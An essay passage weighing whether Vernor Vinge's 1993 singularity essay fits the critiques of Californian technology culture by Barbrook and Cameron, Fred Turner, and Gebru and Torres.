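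## What critics say about California, and whether the essay fits

The best-known critics of Californian technology culture say very little about Vinge. Barbrook and Cameron released two versions of "The Californian Ideology" in 1995, and neither mentions him or the Singularity. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), a history of Stewart Brand and the people around him, does not mention Vinge in its introduction. Anyone who cites these writers to call the 1993 essay Californian therefore has to show that it fits their description. Parts of the essay fit well, but others contradict the critics' account.

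### The ideology and the people who promoted it

Barbrook and Cameron published the shorter version in the magazine *Mute* in September 1995, and Geert Lovink posted the longer one to nettime on 14 December. Both describe West Coast writers, hackers and entrepreneurs who combined the social freedoms of the 1960s New Left with the economics of the New Right. Barbrook and Cameron say these people reconciled the two through technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society develops.

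The ideology offered two rival futures. In one, computer networks would become an "electronic agora", where people gave information away and governed themselves without big business or big government. In the other, networks would become a market where anyone could be a successful entrepreneur. According to Barbrook and Cameron, the ideology's followers believed in both futures and criticised neither.

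Neither future involves superhuman intelligence. Barbrook and Cameron come closest to the subject when they attack the Extropians as a cult that fantasises about leaving the body behind and becoming "living machines". They see the post-human as a dream of privileged people who expect their privilege to make them immortal. Vinge's subtitle includes "the Post-Human Era", and the Extropians debated his idea on their mailing list in 1998, so he was close to what Barbrook and Cameron were attacking.

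Several people who dealt with Vinge were much closer to the Californian Ideology than he was. The shorter version of "The Californian Ideology" names Brand and Kevin Kelly as authors whose books preached the ideology, and both versions call Howard Rheingold the guru of the virtual community. Brand had asked Vinge for the singularity essay, Rheingold was editor of *Whole Earth Review* that winter, and Kelly interviewed Vinge for *Wired*. In the notes to the longer version, Barbrook and Cameron cite *The Shockwave Rider* and *Neuromancer*, the two novels Brand had named alongside "True Names" when he introduced Vinge's essay.

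Barbrook and Cameron cite several articles from *Wired* and were clearly looking for things to attack. If the Singularity had been a central belief of Bay Area technology culture by 1995, they would probably have mentioned it, because a forecast that machines will end the human era is easy to attack. They didn't, which suggests the idea was still marginal there two years after *Whole Earth Review* printed it. This is weak evidence, since a short polemic leaves a lot out.

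People still read "The Californian Ideology" mainly as an account of the technology industry's politics. Schneider (2025) argues in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well* that anyone who rereads it will not be surprised that technology executives stood behind Donald Trump at his inauguration. Vinge's essay is about a very different subject, the technological singularity.

### What made the ideology Californian

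The word "Californian" in the title refers to a class of people as well as a place. In an interview with Schneider (2023) in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook discussed the inspiration he found in *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Engels argue that people's ideas grow out of how they live and work.

Barbrook and Cameron apply this to the skilled workers of the computing and media industries, whom they call the "virtual class". These workers were well paid and had a lot of say over when and where they worked, but they were on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of renewal. An ideology that combined hippie freedom with the market might have appealed to them because their own lives combined the two.

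On this definition, an idea can be Californian because it suits that class, wherever it was first stated. Vinge's essay would have pleased some members of the virtual class, because he told people who designed networks and interfaces that their work was as profound as research on AI. But he also told them that automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, including theirs, whereas Barbrook and Cameron write that nobody can mechanise these workers' labour. If Vinge was right, the virtual class would disappear, along with the bargaining power that made its ideology comfortable.

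This disagreement is about facts rather than politics. Barbrook and Cameron say, without arguing for it, that humans will always have to invent, build and maintain machines. Vinge's forecast depends on machines taking over the inventing. Someone could share all of Barbrook and Cameron's objections to Silicon Valley and still think Vinge was right that machines will do this.

### Turner and the Whole Earth network

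Turner wants to explain how people's view of computers changed. In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because computers stood for a bureaucracy that treated people as data. By the 1990s, many people associated computers with personal freedom. Smaller and cheaper machines were part of the reason, but Turner points out that a computer on an office desk can also tie its user more closely to the corporation, so somebody had to persuade people that computers would set them free.

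Turner gives much of the credit to Brand, who moved between groups that otherwise rarely met and gave them places to meet, which Turner calls "network forums". The *Whole Earth Catalog* offered deerskin jackets for people living in communes alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of machines and living things as systems that process information. It also printed letters from engineers next to reports from rural hippies. Brand and his colleagues later did much the same with the WELL, the Global Business Network and *Wired*.

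Vinge's essay was a natural choice for such a forum, since it came from a NASA symposium and was full of references to science fiction. Turner also claims that ideas that began in these forums became a shared language, which people then took back to their own professions. This is harder to show for the Singularity, which did not originate in one. Kelly asked Vinge about it in *Wired* two years later, but as an idea in the novels, so he may not have got it from the magazine he used to edit.

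The critics disagree about what happened to the counterculture. Barbrook and Cameron describe its defeat, starting with the police raid on People's Park in Berkeley in 1969. On their account, the state crushed the radicals or bought them off, and the survivors settled for whatever freedom the market allowed. Turner thinks one wing of the counterculture, which he calls the New Communalists, had never been interested in that fight. Its members had already turned away from politics in the late 1960s and put their hopes in technology and the transformation of consciousness.

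The essay fits Turner's New Communalists better than it fits Barbrook and Cameron's entrepreneurs. Vinge recommends tools that would join people to computers and to each other, and he doesn't ask anyone to start a company, cut taxes or campaign for a law. The happiest future he describes is a place where "we can truly know one another". He compares the internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster. This is close to the cybernetic view that Turner describes, in which the whole world is a single pattern of information.

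Vinge also gives up the self-sufficient individual, whom Barbrook and Cameron consider the hero of the Californian ideology. Near the end of the essay, he describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves until it is unclear where one person ends. This future would have little appeal for a libertarian who wants the government to leave individuals alone, because it would no longer have distinct individuals.

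However, this resemblance doesn't show that Vinge got the view from hippies. According to Turner, scientists had begun to talk about the world this way in the laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War, and the hippies learned to do so by reading them. Vinge was a mathematician who taught computer science, so he could easily have picked up the view from other scientists.

### Does "NASA" mean "not Californian"?

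Vinge's essay was a paper for a NASA symposium, but that doesn't by itself rule out an origin in the Californian counterculture. It would only do so if the federal government and the counterculture were separate worlds, which is roughly how Brand described them in 1995. Turner recounts that Brand, in a *Time* article headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies", called the computer revolution the real legacy of the sixties generation. Brand, who had asked Vinge for the essay, therefore made one of the best-known claims for a Californian origin, though for computing in general.

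Barbrook and Cameron reply that computing grew on public money. Some of their examples have nothing to do with California:

- The British government gave £17,470 towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator of the nineteenth century.
- IBM, a New York company, built a programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War.
- The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years.

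For the West Coast itself, they point to the irrigation systems, highways, schools and universities that governments paid for, and to the billions of dollars the federal government spent on planes, missiles and electronics from Californian companies. They add that the state's libertarian computer executives happily joined a government-sponsored cartel when Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market.

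Vinge's own career is a small example of Barbrook and Cameron's point about public money, since he took his doctorate at one public university in California and taught at another. NASA also had a large presence in the state, and people from both its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena were at the Ohio symposium. Barbrook and Cameron seem to be right about the money, but we can't infer from it what the engineers it paid for believed.

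Turner makes the stronger claim that the two worlds shared ideas and habits. He describes the weapons laboratories as less conformist than people remember, with scientists, soldiers, technicians and administrators who worked across disciplines, paid little attention to rank, and learned to think of institutions as living systems. The hippies who read Wiener rejected the military but adopted much of this outlook. By the 1990s, Brand's network also included people from the Defense Department and Congress.

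The magazine's history supports Turner's view that Cold War research was one of the network's two sources. The first *Catalog* had a NASA photograph on its cover, and its successor covered space colonies designed with NASA's support for years. But Brand came to the network through the art worlds of San Francisco and New York, and he published the *Catalog* for people who were moving to communes.

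VISION-21 also looks a lot like the research culture that Turner describes. Its members were volunteers inside a federal laboratory who mixed disciplines and distrusted formal committees. The habits that Vinge's two hosts shared may therefore have had a common source. A simpler explanation is that anyone who wants to hear new ideas has to tolerate informality and hold back criticism for a while. Marc Millis, who explained the group's methods in the proceedings, took his main argument from a business book on innovation, not from cybernetics.

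NASA's sponsorship shows very little about how Californian the event was, because NASA would also have been the sponsor if Ames had held the same symposium in Silicon Valley. The argument therefore has to rest on the location and the people. Most attendees lived in Ohio, and the organisers there had booked Vinge without Brand's help. This is some evidence against the claim that the idea began in the Bay Area and spread from there, though the idea's earlier dates are much stronger evidence. It isn't evidence against Barbrook and Cameron's account or Turner's, because neither requires the government to have had no involvement.

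### Fatalism

The essay fits the critique most closely in claiming that nobody can stop what is coming. In the shorter version, Barbrook and Cameron criticize the ideology for its "fatalistic vision" in which the high-tech free market is bound to win. They say its followers believe that governments that interfere only hurt themselves. Vinge made an argument of almost exactly the same form when he wrote that laws against thinking machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

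Vinge's reasons are different. The people Barbrook and Cameron describe want governments to stay out because they trust the market, and Kelly, according to Barbrook and Cameron, treated the market and evolution as the same force. Vinge thought that governments might have good reason to be afraid, but he expected their attempts at control to fail because their rivals wouldn't stop, partly for the sake of military advantage. He never says that the result would be better without regulation.

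Barbrook and Cameron also accept a milder version of this argument. In the longer text, they write that competition will eventually force every major industrial economy to "wire up" its population, and that only the social effects are still undecided. Vinge similarly thinks that the Singularity will come if it can, but that people can still influence how it begins. Barbrook and Cameron were writing in London and were fierce critics of the Californian ideology, so arguing that competition makes a technology inevitable is poor evidence of a Californian outlook.

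The critics' main evidence that people have a choice is Minitel, the online network that the French state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave free terminals to anyone who would do without a paper telephone directory, and millions of people used the network to book tickets, chat and organise politically. Minitel proves that a government can choose what kind of network its citizens get. But an answer to Vinge would need to show that a country could have refused to have a network at all, and Minitel doesn't show that. A better example would be a technology that gave a large advantage to whoever had it but that rival states still agreed not to build.

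Barbrook and Cameron's practical complaint is that fatalism makes political debate look pointless, and Vinge's essay deserves some of that criticism. After telling readers that laws and customs would fail, Vinge lists projects, most of which he says computer science departments could already do. This gave readers in those departments something useful to try, but left everyone else to expect an event that might kill them and to conclude that voting would not help.

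### Optimism, markets and elites

In the ideology that Barbrook and Cameron describe, everybody will be "both hip and rich". Vinge makes no such promise, and he thinks humanity may die out. He is also more tentative about his own proposals than promoters usually are, and is sure only that people should consider them and that they may provide more options.

Vinge presented the idea more hopefully in *Marooned in Realtime*, the novel that had haunted Brand before he printed the essay. One character in it says it is absurd to call the disappearance of humanity "the Extinction". The character calls it a Singularity, and thinks people were on the way to achieving any goal they could state without contradicting themselves.

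But Vinge's gloom alone doesn't exempt him from the criticism, because Barbrook and Cameron call the ideology pessimistic as well as optimistic. They mean that its followers have given up on changing society and expect technology to improve life only for people like themselves. Vinge shares at least the first of these attitudes. He predicts mass unemployment without asking what should happen to the unemployed, and he never mentions poverty or race, which are central to Barbrook and Cameron's picture of California. These omissions aren't strong evidence about his politics, since plenty of technical papers from anywhere in the country would omit the same subjects.

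Vinge and his possible critics, Barbrook and Cameron, agree that elites are a danger. Barbrook and Cameron see the post-human as a biological form of the virtual class's privilege, and Vinge repeats his reviewer's warning about a "rather sinister elite". As a remedy, Barbrook and Cameron want to redistribute wealth and give everyone in Europe a fast network connection at the lowest possible price, while Vinge, who blames the danger on evolution, offers none.

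Vinge adds that competition may no longer need to be so deadly, because losers now copy the winners' tricks and end up inside the winners' enterprises. This is the most market-friendly sentence in the essay. It describes takeovers and hiring generously and leaves out the losers nobody wants to absorb. Barbrook and Cameron, who write about the workers in Silicon Valley's unhealthy chip factories and the poor districts that telephone companies chose not to serve, would probably not have agreed with it.

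Vinge also says that the "very anarchy" of the internet's growth is evidence of its potential. He is praising the volunteers on Usenet who kept one another's computers running. Barbrook and Cameron would have pointed out that the US government paid for much of the internet, but they also give hobbyists like these a large share of the credit. Here Vinge was closer to the left-wing half of the ideology, which hoped for a gift economy, than to the half that wanted a marketplace.

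Vinge was less hopeful about the electronic agora. Followers of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected networks to weaken the powerful, but Vinge warned that automating political meetings would strengthen whoever made the rules. Only the NASA version includes this warning, so the version in the Californian magazine is slightly closer to the Californian ideology. On another subject, the magazine version is further from that ideology than the NASA version.

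### The willing slave

In their harshest charge, Barbrook and Cameron argue that rich white Californians depend on poorer, darker-skinned workers and fear that these workers will one day rebel. They say the search for artificial intelligence expresses a wish for a strong and loyal slave that would never rebel, and they give Isaac Asimov's robot stories as an example of this fantasy.

The best evidence for the charge against Californian fantasies is a passage in the NASA version, which appeared in a federal conference report from Ohio. Vinge calls Asimov's dream of obedient robots "a wonderful one" and asks readers to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities. The magazine version, which readers in California saw, leaves the passage out.

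Vinge didn't expect to get this slave, however, because he thought competition would favour machines without safety rules. Barbrook and Cameron also think the fantasy must fail, but their reason is that machines will always depend on human labour.

### Gebru and Torres on singularitarianism

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres write about a subject much closer to Vinge's. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Globaia's digest of the paper names only two people for singularitarianism, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so Vinge's absence from that list doesn't show that Gebru and Torres overlooked him.

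The digest dates the word "singularitarianism" to 1991 and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the bestseller that spread the belief, to 2005. The 1993 essay therefore came too late to give the movement its name, but Vinge's column in *Omni* or *Marooned in Realtime* could have, since both came out in the 1980s.

Torres has since given a short history of the whole group of movements, which dates the group to the early 1990s and traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century philosophy. Torres says the group became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. If these dates are right, Silicon Valley took up the ideas on a large scale more than twenty years after Vinge spoke in Ohio. That fits the weaker form of the Californian origin claim but is hard to reconcile with the strong form, even though the dates come from someone who is among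 the fiercest critics of Silicon Valley's beliefs.

Gebru and Torres also criticize these movements' values, arguing that the movements inherited a fixation on intelligence from eugenics. Vinge does put minds on a single scale, with animals below us and superhuman beings above, and he uses written intelligence tests to show how capable a person with a computer could be. But he doesn't rank living people or try to decide who should have children, as eugenicists did. He gives only one line to improving the human brain by biological means in his list of four routes, and the embryo experiments he proposes are on animals.

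Vinge's views also fit poorly with the movement's promises. The digest quotes Kurzweil as saying that people will transcend their frail bodies and that illness will end. Vinge thought immortality might be possible if everything went as well as it could, but he explained why even that would be troubling.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether we can learn anything from the label about the people it covers. We learn little from it about Vinge. It would group him with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky because all three expected machines to surpass us, but they disagreed about whether to look forward to it, and Yudkowsky changed his mind.

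### Three explanations

The strongest evidence for calling the essay Californian is the people connected to it. Vinge had lived in the state for more than twenty years. He discussed his draft with an engineer from Sun Microsystems, and he wrote the magazine version because Brand asked him to. *Wired* later interviewed him, the Long Now Foundation invited him to San Francisco, and a Bay Area school named itself after the Singularity. Turner explains these connections by describing how Brand's circle habitually carried ideas from one group to another until everybody used the same words. None of the other people who helped spread the essay had nearly as much reach.

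Almost all of this happened too late to explain where the idea came from. Vinge had been writing about superhuman intelligence since his schooldays, and Brand found the idea in one of his novels. Turner's account is about how ideas spread, so it can support only the weaker form of the claim. It is also unclear how much Brand's circle helped spread the idea of the Singularity in the first few years, since Barbrook and Cameron described the circle's beliefs in 1995 without mentioning it.

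Vinge started in Michigan, named the Singularity in Pittsburgh and first published the word in New York. Good had described the intelligence explosion in England, von Neumann, on the East Coast, had talked about a singularity, and the essay's first audience was mostly from around Cleveland. This is enough to show that the idea didn't begin in the Bay Area, but it doesn't tie the idea to any other place. Pittsburgh, for example, was just where Vinge happened to be on a panel when he named the Singularity.

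Turner's history also makes the East Coast and the Bay Area look less separate. Von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who recorded his remark, both worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. They belonged to the research world whose ideas later reached readers of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. The remark Vinge quotes and the magazine that printed him could therefore both have distant origins in that world. Most American writing about computers could too, so this shared origin is a weak explanation of any one essay.

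The other possibility is that science fiction and the early internet mattered more than any place. The essay would still exist without Brand, in the NASA version that later writers mostly cite. Without the symposium, Brand would probably still have got an article from Vinge, though not this one. But if Vinge had not written novels and stories, neither Brand nor the symposium's Ohio organisers would have had much reason to ask a computer science teacher at San Diego State about the future of intelligence. The organisers wanted people with two careers, and Vinge's second was writing fiction.

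The internet played a much larger part in the essay's history after 1993 than before. The organisers advertised the symposium on Usenet, and people online gave Vinge pointers when he was looking for the source of Good's Meta-Golden Rule. Later he let anyone copy the essay, so the text from the Californian magazine is still available on a university page in Pittsburgh.

Barbrook and Cameron would probably object that science fiction has politics too. Even though Asimov lived in New York, they trace part of the Californian ideology to him and Robert Heinlein, whose novels they describe as full of traders, inventors and pirate captains. They also complain about the lone hacker of cyberpunk fiction. The hackers in "True Names", who hide behind false names, are closer to that figure than anything in the 1993 essay. So the novels could have spread a Californian outlook, in Barbrook and Cameron's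 sense, to readers in Cleveland who had never been to California.

Science fiction explains how Landis and Brand came across the idea, but not why so many of the companies now trying to build such machines are around San Francisco. People all over the world read these novels, and hardly any of them started an AI company. Explaining the companies' location would mean looking at investors, universities and defence contracts, and Barbrook and Cameron's history of public money would be a better place to start than Vinge's list of sources.
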